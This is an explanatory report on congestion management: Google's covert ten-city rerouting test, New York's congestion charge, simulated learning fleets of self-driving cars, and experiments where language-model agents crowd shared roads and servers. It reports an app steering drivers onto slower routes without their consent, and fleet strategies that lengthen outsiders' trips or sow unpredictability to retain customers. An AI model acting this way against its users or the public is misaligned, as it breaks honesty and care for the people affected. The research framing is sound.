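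The test does show that a company can make chosen roads less attractive across a whole city. A similar penalty could keep many drivers off Baxter Street in Los Angeles, which Google's subsidiary Waze reportedly refused to remove from its shortcuts.

The headline of Smith (2026) states the main objection to how Google ran the test: *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*. Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the cities or the rerouted drivers. *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route* (Roepel, 2026) notes that users could still choose another route. But a driver who assumes that the app has recommended the fastest route has little reason to look for another. Whether Google needed drivers' consent depends on what an assistant owes its user.

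### If the roads get faster, more people drive

When driving gets easier, people drive more, an effect called *induced demand*. *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) cites studies finding that new roads do little to raise speeds because people drive proportionally more.

Alexandre Bayen, a co-author of the Google study, told SFGate that this was why the researchers "only operated at the margin." They wanted gains that would add up across a city but be too small for people to notice and start driving more.

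The experiment could not test this idea. People learn over weeks whether a trip is worth making by car, and they didn't know which days were treatment days. Any extra drivers would therefore have appeared on both treatment and non-treatment days, and comparing them would not have revealed the increase.

New traffic may erode even small gains. Few people would notice a saving of 13 seconds, but in a large city some are always close to switching between car and train, and a slight permanent improvement could lead them to drive. The extra traffic would probably be slight too. A scheme that tried to capture most of the possible saving would attract more traffic, and Google's results can't show how much of the gain would last.

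Extra trips presumably benefit the people who make them, but they bring back the delay that the scheme was meant to remove, along with the noise and fumes.

### Nine dollars to enter Manhattan

A road charge limits induced demand because drivers attracted by the faster roads also have to pay. New York's charge covers Manhattan up to and including 60th Street, except for the FDR Drive and the West Side Highway.

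The driver of a car with an electronic tag pays $9 a day to enter between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays or between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekends, and a quarter of that at other times. The daytime charge for trucks and buses is $14.40 to $21.60. Taxi passengers pay 75 cents a trip, and Uber and Lyft passengers pay $1.50. Residents with low incomes get half off after their first ten trips in a month. The car rate will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

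The charge depends on the time of day rather than on traffic, and drivers respond to the schedule. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) runs the program and spends the revenue on public transit. Its *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) compares weekday entries in each hour before and after the charge was introduced. Entries rose only between 4 and 5 a.m., just before the full price begins. They fell most between 5 and 7 a.m., and fell by nearly 20 percent between 7 and 9 p.m., just before the price drops. A toll based on delay would discourage driving most when the streets are most crowded, which in this part of Manhattan has historically been the afternoon.

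### Fewer cars, and several answers about speed

About 11 percent fewer vehicles entered the area between January and October 2025 than the MTA estimates would have entered without the charge. The estimate assumes that traffic would have stayed near its 2022 and 2023 levels, adjusted for season. Charges in Stockholm, London, Milan and Singapore also cut traffic by 10 percent or more, according to *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026).

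The distance people drove inside the zone fell by an estimated 7.1 percent, the average of two models that used different location data. This figure is uncertain because the models disagree widely. The MTA reports a drop of 3.7 percent from one and 10.5 percent from the other.

Traffic across the boundary has not rebounded. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) calculates from the MTA's camera counts that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4 percent below those of a year earlier. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7 percent, while those by taxis and other hired cars, which make up more than a third of the weekday total, rose by 2 percent. Cook and colleagues mention other economists' argument that the charge per taxi or Uber trip is too low, since one such trip probably causes as much congestion as a trip in a private car.

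The effect on speed is harder to establish. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) used Google Maps data to compare New York with a *synthetic control*, a weighted combination of other large American cities that stands in for New York without the charge. Several of these researchers also worked on Google's ten-city test. Other sources, including a Transportation Research Board presentation, simply compare New York before and after the charge.

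| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues | Streets in the zone, compared with an estimate of speeds without the charge | 11% faster |
| MTA | The zone and its two exempt highways during full-price hours, January–October 2025 compared with 2024 | 4.6% faster |
| MTA | Bridges and tunnels into the area, weekday mornings, same months | 23% faster |
| TRB | Trips entirely within the business district, 2025 compared with 2024 | 1% faster |
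| SparkyData | The city's measure of yellow-taxi speeds | 6.5 mph, the lowest in the city's open records |

A before-and-after comparison includes the effects of everything else that changed. In the first two months, the average peak-hour speed in the zone rose from 8.2 to 9.7 miles per hour, or 18 percent. Traffic sped up in other cities too, so Cook and colleagues attributed a 15 percent increase to the charge in their first draft. Their later estimate of 11 percent is higher than the MTA's raw gain, perhaps because traffic would otherwise have slowed down, although the two studies also cover different roads and use different data.

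The synthetic control is the best evidence of the charge's own effect. Its main weakness is that it cannot separate that effect from the effects of other changes unique to New York, such as new street designs. These changes may also explain why taxis are so slow. SparkyData points out that the number of vehicles entering this part of Manhattan has fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s, yet taxis slowed through the 2010s. Speed also depends on how long vehicles stay and how much road they have.

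Cook and colleagues found that speeds were 15 percent higher in the first four months and 10 percent higher after that. Induced demand may explain the decline, with some drivers returning once they learned that the roads were faster.

### Most of the time saved is outside the zone

Before the charge began, most economists in a survey were unsure whether it would push traffic onto nearby roads. Evidence from other cities was mixed. A study of London found less traffic on free roads leading to the center, while one of Milan found more traffic on roads that offered a way around it.

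Cook and colleagues measured this in New York by calculating the share of drivers on each road who had also driven in the zone before the charge. On roads where that share was at least 80 percent, such as the approaches through the Lincoln and Holland tunnels, speeds rose by 6.4 percent. On highways and main roads where it was below 20 percent, they rose by 1 to 1.5 percent. Trips entirely outside the zone became 0.4 to 1.9 percent faster.

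These small gains add up because there are so many of these trips. Jalopnik's *Manhattan's Congestion Pricing Also Slashed Drive Times In The Suburbs* reports that drivers save 461,000 hours a week and that most of the saving goes to people who travel entirely outside the zone.

The improvement may not have reached every area. Cook and colleagues found that speeds on roads in the Bronx fell by 2.5 percent in the first two months. In a later study covering a longer period, they found little evidence of slowdowns anywhere that would offset the gains.

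People who live beside the roads have gained less than drivers. The NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026) found that pollution held steady or improved slightly. Cook and colleagues found no detectable effect on fine particles in the air.

### Who pays and who decides

| | Google's ten-city test | New York's charge |
|---|---|---|
| Main change | Different routes for under 2% of trips | 11% fewer vehicles entering |
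| Speed on the main target | About 2% higher | 11% higher |
| Wider effect | 0.35% higher speeds on all affected roads | 0.4–1.9% faster trips outside the zone |
| Who bears the cost | Diverted drivers, in time | Drivers who pay, and people who give up a trip |
| Who decides | Google | The state, with federal approval |

The charge had the larger effect, but it also places a larger burden on drivers. Cook and colleagues found that trips into the zone became 3.7 percent faster and trips out of it 6.2 percent faster. The average trip in had taken 36 minutes. If the trip home took as long, a commuter now saves a little over 3 minutes a day for $9. Counting only the time saved, the charge is worth paying only for someone who values an hour at about $160 or more. Most drivers who pay are therefore probably worse off unless they benefit from how the money is spent, as with the toll in Pigou's example.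 The MTA collected $578 million in 2025, according to TRB.

Google's test charged drivers nothing and probably added only a little time to each diverted driver's trip. But those drivers didn't know they were giving up any time, while drivers in New York can see the congestion charge and decide whether to pay it.

New Yorkers also had many chances to object. The state authorized the charge in 2019. It was due to start in 2024 at $15, but the governor paused it that June and revived it in November at $9. Opponents have repeatedly challenged it in court. In March 2026, Judge Lewis Liman ruled against the Trump administration's attempt to end it, and the federal transportation department appealed in June. Yemi's *Trump DOJ scrambles for new excuse after judge’s 'breathtaking' rebuke* describes the case. In July, Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing* reported that a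 federal appeals court had rejected two suburban counties' claims that the charge was discriminatory and restricted the right to travel. On November 24, Political Wire's *Judge Blocks Trump From Killing NYC Congestion Pricing* (2026) reported another ruling against the administration, and Governor Kathy Hochul said the charge was "here to stay."

Public opinion can change once people have tried a charge. In Stockholm, support rose from 36 percent before the launch to 66 percent a year later. Only 29 percent of New York residents supported their city's charge in December 2024, just before it began. Drivers in Google's ten cities had no comparable chance to judge the test. Its effects were too small to notice, and Google has not said whether it told drivers about it.

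Bayen suggested to SFGate that city officials could use the findings to reduce congestion on a larger scale. A city could then choose which roads to protect, and the public could question its choices. But the city would need the app companies to carry out those choices, whereas New York could install its toll cameras without their cooperation.

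## Simulated fleets of self-driving cars that learn their routes

A navigation app can only recommend a route, and most commuters in the Enschede test did not take the detour their app suggested. Self-driving cars remove this obstacle because the software that picks the route also drives the car. A company with thousands of these cars could decide how much weight to give its passengers' time relative to everyone else's.

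Researchers study this decision using *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries different actions, gets a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to favor those that earn more. The reward can depend on the car's own travel time, the fleet's, everyone's, or the delay the car causes others. A car rewarded for its own short trips is user-aligned, while one rewarded for short trips overall is *collective-aligned*, meaning designed to advance the goals of everyone its choices affect.

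Most of these experiments come from one group at Jagiellonian University in Kraków, Poland, and share a design. Simulated human drivers make the same trip every day and learn from experience which of a few routes is fastest. After 200 to 1,000 days, the researchers replace some of them with self-driving cars that make the same trips and also learn which routes to take. The traffic simulator SUMO moves each vehicle through the streets and supplies the travel times. The self-driving cars drive exactly like the human-driven ones, so any change in traffic comes from their choice of routes.

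### Six rewards in a Hungarian town

*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) compared six rewards for self-driving cars on the simulated streets of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. Each of 1,200 drivers had three routes to choose from. After 1,000 days, self-driving cars replaced 377 of the drivers. Each car learned with its own small neural network and could not communicate with the others. The cars learned for 3,000 days while the human drivers kept their habits, and then both groups adapted to each other for another 2,000 days.

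| Reward | What the car tries to achieve | Learning cars' trips | Human drivers' trips | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Short trip for itself | 4.6% shorter | 0.7% longer | 1.0% shorter |
| Collaborative | Short trips for itself and the other learning cars | 4.3% shorter | 0.7% longer | 0.9% shorter |
| Social | Short trips for itself and everyone | 4.2% shorter | 0.7% longer | 0.9% shorter |
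| Competitive | Short trip for itself, long trips for humans | 4.6% shorter | 0.8% longer | 0.9% shorter |
| Altruistic | Short average trip for everyone | 23.1% longer | 0.3% shorter | 7.1% longer |
| Malicious | Long trips for humans | 36.3% longer | 5.4% longer | 15.1% longer |

The first four rewards had almost the same effect. The learning cars did better, the human drivers did slightly worse, and the average trip got slightly shorter. For the one start and destination that Akman and colleagues examined closely, the learning cars crowded onto the best routes, and a few human drivers moved to the worst one. The results are averages of only three runs, so the small differences between the four rewards mean little.

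The altruistic cars' only goal was a short average trip for everyone, yet they made the average trip 7 percent longer. This is probably because an average hides the effect of any one car. If a better route saves a total of one minute across 300 vehicles, the average falls by only 0.2 seconds, which is easy to miss when other cars' choices change it by more than that every day. A car with the selfish reward gets a much clearer signal, because any time it saves on its own trip counts in full. This would also explain why adding everyone's average to the social reward made so little difference.

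### Why ten learners can fail where one succeeds

Even cars trained only to minimize their own travel time can learn badly. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, tested this with 22 drivers and two roads. Where the roads meet, cars from the shorter road must give way to cars from the longer one. If everyone takes the short road, the average trip is 53 seconds, which is both a user equilibrium and the system optimum. If everyone takes the long road, the average is 66 seconds. This is also an equilibrium, because a single driver who switched to the short road would have to wait for the others at the junction.

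The simulation started with all drivers on the short road. When one driver was replaced with a learning car, every learning method soon found that the short road was best. When ten were replaced, five of the seven methods were still choosing almost at random after 8,000 simulated days, or about 22 years of daily commuting. The ten cars' trips then averaged 68 to 72 seconds, and the human drivers' trips averaged 66 to 72. The other two methods found the short road, but only after thousands of days. Problems began with as few as three to five learning cars.

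A learning car judges each road by its past travel times, which works only if those times are a good guide to future travel times. With one learning car, they are a good guide because the other 21 drivers do the same thing every day. With ten, the time on each road depends on nine other cars that are also experimenting. Whenever one of them tries the long road, cars on the short road have to wait at the junction, so the short road looks slow. Some of those cars then switch to the long road and hold up others.

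Drivers who all adjust at once can cause similar trouble without any machine learning. In an example from *The Futility of Being Selfish* (2020), traffic settled by the ninth round when half the drivers first switched to their fastest routes, but kept swinging between two patterns when all of them switched at once.

Human drivers can make the problem worse by reacting. When Psarou and colleagues let the simulated humans change roads too, the two successful methods moved traffic from the good equilibrium to the bad one, and human trips rose to 74 and 78 seconds. However, these humans had a fixed 10 percent chance of switching roads, and that crude rule may explain some of the delay. The learning cars did not always harm human drivers. When everyone started on the long road and the humans stayed there, the humans' trips became very slightly shorter, because cars on that road have priority at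 the junction. Where the learning failed, the learning cars themselves were delayed.

Results on larger networks were mixed. *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) tested four learning methods on three real road networks in France and Germany, where 40 percent of the cars were learning. Only one method beat the human drivers' earlier times, in two of three runs on the smallest network. On all three networks, the learning cars did worse than cars that always took whichever route would be fastest on empty roads. But the cars in Csömör did shorten their trips, so whether learning helps seems to depend on both the roads and the learning method.

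### A reward that counts the delay to others

One way to make learning easier is to tell each car how much delay it caused. In Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, each car learns to minimize

own travel time + β × total delay to all other vehicles

Here β is a social weight, and the delay again comes from rerunning the simulation without the car.

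When β is 1, this reward favors the routes that minimize everyone's total travel time. Let T be the total travel time of all vehicles, and let T₀ be the total for the other vehicles if the car were absent. The car's own time plus the delay it causes is T − T₀. The car's choice of route cannot affect T₀, so it can reduce this sum only by reducing T. The altruistic cars in Csömör had almost the same goal, but their reward also varied with everything the other cars did. Subtracting T₀ removes much of that variation.

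An earlier paper by Psarou and colleagues, from October 2025, tested a similar reward on the two roads with the junction. In place of the total delay, it used

sum of tanh(delay to each other vehicle)

The function tanh squeezes each delay to between −1 and 1, so one very long delay cannot dominate the sum. In one traffic pattern, a car on the long road delayed a car on the short road by 21 seconds. The selfish reward does not reflect this delay, but the new reward immediately penalizes the first car's choice for it.

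| Reward | Learning cars' average trip | Human drivers' average trip |
|---|---|---|
| Own time only | 62–66 seconds | 62–70 seconds |
| Own time and delay to others | 57–60 seconds | 51–52 seconds |

Two of the three learning methods came close to the best pattern after about 100 days, and the third needed about 400. Counting only the delay to other learning cars worked about as well as counting the delay to everyone.

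On these roads, though, the best pattern for everyone is also an equilibrium, so no car has to give up a better route to help the others. The experiment shows that the added term helps cars find a pattern that works for all of them, but it can't show whether they would still benefit where the best route for one car conflicts with what is best for other people.

Psarou and colleagues also tried the reward in the French town of Saint-Arnoult, where the equilibrium and the optimum differ. Ten of the 111 vehicles were learning cars. When the reward counted the delay to everyone, six of the ten had shorter trips, but total travel time fell by only 5 seconds out of about 27,500. The ten cars together saved 7 seconds, nearly all of it on one car's trip.

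The 2026 paper is a better test. It used 1,035 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt and 523 in the French town of Provins, and trained the cars for 10,000 days. These are the results for Ingolstadt with 40 percent learning cars, compared with traffic before they arrived:

| Weight on others' delay (β) | Human drivers' trips | Learning cars' trips | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% longer | 3.7% shorter | 0.5% shorter |
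| 0.1 | 1.1% longer | 3.8% shorter | 0.9% shorter |
| 0.2 | About 1.0% longer | About 2.5% shorter | About 0.4% shorter |

A weight of 0.1 removed about a third of the harm to human drivers without harming the learning cars. Psarou and colleagues conclude that the learning cars also gained, but their gain of 0.05 percentage points is much smaller than the variation between runs. The human drivers were still worse off than before the learning cars arrived.

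Higher weights eventually made traffic as a whole slower. This is odd because a weight of 1 matches the collective goal exactly, so the cause is more likely to be how the cars learn than the goal. The delay to others is a sum of more than a thousand small differences, many of them probably accidental, and a higher weight amplifies this noise. The cars could also get stuck in a pattern that no single car can improve, like the four altruists in the example with three towns.

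The method also requires a lot of computation. Training in Ingolstadt took about four million extra simulations, one for each learning car on each day. To save computing time, Psarou and colleagues tried giving the social reward only to the tenth of learning cars whose routes affected traffic most. Those cars' trips became 0.2 percent longer while the other learning cars' trips became 4.2 percent shorter, so a passenger who knew this would prefer a car without the social reward.

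### Coordinating for members or for everyone

Each car in these experiments learns separately, but a company could plan all of its cars' routes together. Suppose its fleet makes up 40 percent of the traffic on Pigou's two roads, and everyone else takes whichever road is faster.

| What the fleet minimizes | Average trip in the fleet | Other drivers' trip | Average, all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
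| Each car's own time, separately | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| The fleet's total time | 54 min | 48 min | 50.4 min |
| Everyone's total time | 60 min | 36 min | 45.6 min |

A fleet that coordinates for its own members sends half of its cars to the slow road, because this speeds up the other half. Everyone outside the fleet also benefits, by more than the average member does. The fleet doesn't send more cars to the slow road, because it gives no weight to the additional time outsiders would save. A fleet that coordinates for everyone acts like the planner in Stackelberg routing and sends all of its cars to the slow road, so its members gain nothing.

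In *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025) studied fleets of connected autonomous vehicles (CAVs) in a model with 1,000 drivers, a short road and a longer one with more room. A central operator correctly predicts how many people will take each road that day and then assigns the fleet's cars, rather than having the fleet learn by trial and error.

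In this model, a small fleet that serves only its members harms everyone else. Some of the simulated people prefer the longer road even when it is slower, which leaves the short road faster than it would be at equilibrium. The fleet sends all its cars to the short road and slows it down for the people already using it. Once the fleet has more than about 25 percent of the traffic, it starts sending cars to the longer road to avoid delaying its own members. Everyone's trips then take less time than before the fleet arrived, and outsiders gain most, as on Pigou's roads. A fleet that minimizes everyone's travel time slows its own members' trips unless it controls a very large share of the traffic.

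A company may care more about winning customers than about either group's travel time. When Jamróz and colleagues let drivers join or leave the fleet, the strategies that deliberately lengthened outsiders' trips attracted the most members.

*Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) explains how unpredictable traffic could help a fleet keep its customers. For example, two identical roads might each take 10 + 40x minutes, where x is the share of traffic using that road. If a fleet carrying everyone splits its cars evenly, every trip takes 30 minutes, and anyone who would rather drive has no reason to stay. If the fleet instead picks a road at random each day and sends three quarters of its cars there, that road takes 40 minutes and the other takes 20.

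A driver who leaves the fleet doesn't know which road will be clear, so the trip takes 30 minutes on average and sometimes 40. The fleet can keep the quarter of its customers most reluctant to stay by always giving them the clear road. The rest may accept 40-minute trips if they care enough about not having to drive. The fleet then keeps everyone, but the average trip rises from 30 minutes to 35.

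This is a theoretical possibility, and nobody has observed a company doing it. Competition might also change the result. *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (2026) extends the model to several fleets that compete for drivers.

### From small towns to real fleets

The simulated trips are short, averaging about three to four minutes on the three networks in the *URB* tests, so a 4 percent saving is less than ten seconds. Cars choose one of a few routes before leaving and can't change it on the way, and the same people make the same trips at the same time every day. In the 2026 experiments, the human drivers also kept their old habits throughout the cars' training and testing. Real drivers would look for better routes, which could reduce the harm to them or, as on the two roads with the junction, make traffic worse for everyone.

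Other researchers have studied route learning. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Markov Routing Games* (2020), for example, lets cars choose a road at each junction and works through a case in which two cars' best choices form an equilibrium. But the comparisons of fleet rewards described here all come from the Kraków group, and most use the same simulator and similar models of human drivers, so an unrealistic assumption in those models could affect many of the results.

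Self-driving cars already operate in several cities, but these papers assume rather than show that companies will use this kind of learning to choose routes. Psarou, Akman and colleagues argue in *Collaboration Between the City and the Machine Learning Community is Crucial* that city authorities should monitor and evaluate companies' routing algorithms. A city would need to measure how travel times change for people outside the fleet, not just know what reward a company uses, because the altruistic cars in Csömör slowed down the traffic they were supposed to improve.

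## Experiments with language-model agents sharing roads and other limited resources

The self-driving cars in the Kraków simulations needed many simulated days, often thousands, to learn which roads to take. A *language-model agent* is a program in which a large language model reads a situation and chooses actions. It can read a traffic message in plain English and pick a road on the first day.

When many language-model agents share a road or a server, two things can go wrong. In *selfish competence*, each agent makes the best choice for its own user, but the group does worse as a result, as on Pigou's roads. In *correlated error*, agents built on the same model all make the same mistake, and any one of them would have done better by choosing differently. Researchers can distinguish the two by holding the other agents' choices fixed and checking whether one agent could gain by changing its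 own. If it could, that agent is also failing its own user.

### Fifty commuters built on one model

In the main experiment of *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, 50 agents each commute on one of two identical roads. All the agents run on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini with step-by-step reasoning switched off. A trip on a road with n agents takes 20 + 80 × n/50 minutes. An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip, while a road carrying nearly all the agents takes almost 100 minutes.

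The agents are assigned roads at random on the first day and choose their own for the next 59. Each agent sees the rules, the roads it took and its travel times over the last five days, and a daily traffic message. It cannot communicate with the others, but it is instructed to consider how they might react to the same information. The researchers tried four versions of the message and ran each ten times.

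| Daily message | Agents choosing the road that was less crowded yesterday | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 min |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 69% | 71 min |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 54% | 64 min |
| The same tip, with a warning that many others may follow it | 4% | 95 min |

If a share p of the agents use one road, the average trip takes 60 + 160 × (p − 1/2)² minutes, so an uneven split adds the same delay whichever road is busier. When 96 percent of agents choose the road that was quieter the day before, most of the traffic switches roads every day, and when only 4 percent do, most of it stays on the same road. In both cases nearly all the agents are stuck on one congested road, and the average trip takes about 94 minutes by the formula. If each agent had chosen by coin toss, the average would have been 60.8 minutes.

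The warning led most agents to avoid the recommended road, as one would expect if they predicted a rush to it, so no rush came. The road stayed nearly empty, and the next day's message recommended it again with the same warning. Experience did not correct the mistake. In similar runs with 20 agents, agents changed roads after only 3 percent of slow trips, and the few that had a fast trip on the empty road went back to the crowded one the next day. When the researchers extended the ten original runs to 100 days, the pattern continued in all of them.

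With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. Any one of the 47 could switch alone and arrive in 26.4 minutes, saving about 69 minutes, so the split is not a user equilibrium. The agents' errors are highly correlated, since 47 of the 50 chose the same slower road.

In one run, 89 percent of the reasons agents gave for their choices mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. That fits the explanation, but the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its choice. The tests that changed the message are stronger evidence. When agents that had been receiving travel times got the tip and warning instead, none took the less crowded road the next day, and the average trip time rose from 72 minutes to between 91 and 96.

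### Other messages and other models

Warning five or ten agents in a group of 20 shortened the average trip, but warning fifteen or all twenty lengthened it. Agents that weren't warned received the previous day's travel times. The average trip took 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five, 69 with ten, 80 with fifteen and 95 with all twenty.

About 70 percent of agents that see travel times choose the road that was quieter the day before, which is too many, and about 4 percent of warned agents do, which is far too few. In a mixture with 30 percent warned agents, about 50 percent would choose that road on average (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 4). Trips took somewhat longer than they would with a steady 50 percent split, because the split still varied from day to day.

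Giving the agents the previous day's travel times had mixed effects. It cut the average trip from 95 minutes to 86 when the agents also received both the tip and the warning. But with the tip alone, the average trip rose from 64 minutes to 80, because 82 percent of the agents then followed the tip.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash also took the recommended road less often when warned. The share fell from about a quarter to 13 percent. Their trips became only 3 to 5 minutes longer, partly because the warning made their choices steadier from day to day. Neither model stuck to one road for long periods as GPT-5.4 mini did.

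Switching on reasoning cut the average time for warned agents using GPT-5.4 mini from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents using the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even when they got the tip without the warning, and averaged 92 minutes. Thinking about how others will react doesn't help an agent much if the others reason the same way and reach the same answer.

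### People took the road that the agents avoided

The researchers also recruited 240 people to play the game in twelve groups of 20, with a bonus for short trips. Groups that saw travel times averaged 62.0 minutes and groups that saw the tip and warning averaged 61.8, about what coin tosses would give. Agents in groups of the same size averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

People varied more than the agents in how often they followed the tip. Under the warning, 98 of 100 agents followed it less than a tenth of the time, compared with 11 of 120 people. Some people nearly always followed it, and the average across all people was 51 percent. This variety may explain why the roads stayed balanced, although the experiment did not test it separately.

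Another 240 people then shared the roads with agents, and all of them received the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI-controlled but not how many. Each row shows the average over eight groups.

| Players | Agents' average trip | People's average trip | Everyone's average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 15 people | 61 min | 61 min | 61 min |
| 10 agents, 10 people | 67 min | 57 min | 62 min |
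| 15 agents, 5 people | 80 min | 44 min | 71 min |

In games with 15 agents and five people, all the agents chose the same road in 80 percent of rounds. That road then takes 80 minutes, while the other takes only 40 if all five people use it. People learned to do this, taking the recommended road 62 percent of the time early in these games and 95 percent in the last ten rounds. They could have done little more to balance the roads, because the average travel time is 70 minutes even when every person takes the quieter road.

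The group averaged 71 minutes, compared with 96 for an all-agent group, but travel times within it were unequal. If each agent had been choosing for a user, those users would have spent nearly twice as long on the road as people who chose for themselves. The exact effect of the number of agents is less certain, because the researchers filled the groups in order, starting with those that had the most people, so players in different groups joined at different times.

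### Better records on Braess's network

Agents, like people, can also choose routes that leave everyone worse off. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o play the Braess game that Rapoport and colleagues had tested with students. At the game's equilibrium, all 18 players use the harmful link.

A language model has no memory of earlier rounds unless the program includes them in its instructions, so researchers must decide how to present them. Goodyear and colleagues varied this record in three ways. It was either the full conversation so far or a short summary, it reported either the agent's earnings or its *regret* (how much more the best route would have earned), and it covered either the agent's own choices or everyone's. The table shows how many of the 18 agents used the link, averaged over 40 rounds.

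| Form of the history | Own choices only | Everyone's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, earnings | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Full conversation, regret | 17.5 | 9.9 |
| Summary, earnings | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| Summary, regret | 17.7 | 17.4 |

The students averaged 14.8. An experimenter could therefore make the agents look either more or less cautious than people just by changing the record, which is a good reason to distrust a single comparison.

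Using the link is never worse for an agent than its other routes, so the records that brought agents closest to equilibrium also left the group worse off. On the network without the link, clearer records helped the group by correcting the agents' mistakes. Agents that saw the full conversation tended to crowd onto one of the two routes, leaving only about 15 percent on the other, compared with about 40 percent when agents saw summaries. Agents lose an average of 340 points when they split 15 to 3, compared with 300 when they split evenly.

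### Servers left idle by correct information

Agents can make correlated errors even without a misleading message. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one computing job and chose between two servers. Server A broke down and later recovered, but the shared status report still listed it as unavailable.

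The agents first had to discover that server A had recovered. In a controlled test where nobody had yet tried server A, agents that had not been told it might recover never chose it in 1,152 decisions. A 69-word explanation that recovery was possible, combined with a report whose figures were marked as old, led GPT-6 Luna to try server A 58 percent of the time and Claude Haiku 5.5 to try it 99 percent.

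In the next test, one job had succeeded on server A, and every agent saw the record of it. Nine jobs remained, with one round left before the deadline. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, so at most eight of the nine could finish.

Agents using GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to server A, which completed six jobs while server B was idle. Agents using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite tended to choose server B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 jobs on average.

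If the other eight agents all choose server A, the ninth has a 6 in 9 chance of finishing its job there but would be certain to finish on server B. So crowding onto A was again a mistake for each agent as well as for the group. The agents had not been told that only nine jobs remained, which partly excuses the mistake. But when the researchers gave Luna and Haiku this number, Haiku still always chose server A, and Luna's choices did not improve overall.

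Every agent in a group received the same text, so each picked a server at random with the same probabilities. Even with the best possible probability of choosing server A, about 74 percent, the group would complete only 7.4 jobs on average. Most of the models chose server A with a probability much closer to 100 percent.

Ezaki and colleagues tested whether identical inputs were the cause by adding a random number to each agent's text without explaining what it was for. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other, each saw a different one. Both conditions used the same set of texts across all groups.

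| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.0 jobs | 5.1 jobs | 7.3 jobs |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.0 jobs | 5.5 jobs | 7.3 jobs |

The agents chose server A about equally often whether their numbers matched or differed, so the gain came only from agents in the same group making different choices. Sol, for example, sent nearly all requests with a number below 0.7 to server A and about two thirds of the rest to server B, without being asked to.

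Haiku ignored the numbers, and Luna almost entirely ignored them. Haiku spread its requests only when it received an explicit rule. When the rule sent agents with low numbers to server B and let the others choose, Haiku's average rose from 6.0 jobs to 7.3. When the rule instead sent the others to server A, Sol and Haiku both followed it exactly and completed about 7.5 jobs.

Crowding onto one server also did no harm when there was enough capacity. With six jobs left instead of nine, or with one more round before the deadline, Haiku's agents still all chose server A and finished every job that could be finished.

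### Do more capable agents cause more overload?

Two studies suggest that more capable agents can make overload worse, but neither isolates the effect of capability well. In both, agents repeatedly decide whether to request a resource that can serve only some of them. An agent gains a point if it requests the resource when there is room or stays out when there is not, and loses a point otherwise.

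Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested groups of three and four agents. When four agents shared a resource with room for two, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded it in 72.5 percent of rounds, and the smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8 percent. If each agent had decided by coin toss, they would have overloaded it in 31 percent.

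The agents' instructions also gave them different personalities, and these and other settings varied between runs. Mori and Johnson warn that this variation may account for part of the difference. Personality alone could matter more than model size. In groups of three large models with room for one, overload ranged from 25 percent for agents described as cautious to 89 percent for those described as optimistic.

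The proposed explanation is that similar reasoning leads agents to make similar choices. If the choices of any two of N agents have a correlation of ρ, the variance of total demand is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be if the agents chose independently. With 50 agents, a correlation of only 0.1 makes the variance almost six times as large.

Acting together can't fully explain the result for the larger models, though. If four agents averaged two requests a round, three or more of them could make requests in the same round at most two thirds of the time, however synchronized they were. The overload rate was 72.5 percent, so the agents were also requesting too often.

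It is also unclear how many of these requests were mistakes, because the overload rate combines two cases. If all four agents make a request, any of them would gain by staying out. But if three do, none of them gains by withdrawing alone, because there would then be room for the other two and staying out would count as wrong.

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied seven agents that used small, older models (versions of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT). A program showed each model the number of requests in recent rounds and read the probabilities the model assigned to the next number. Those probabilities determined how likely the agent was to make a request. Some agents acted on the model's forecast, and others did the opposite.

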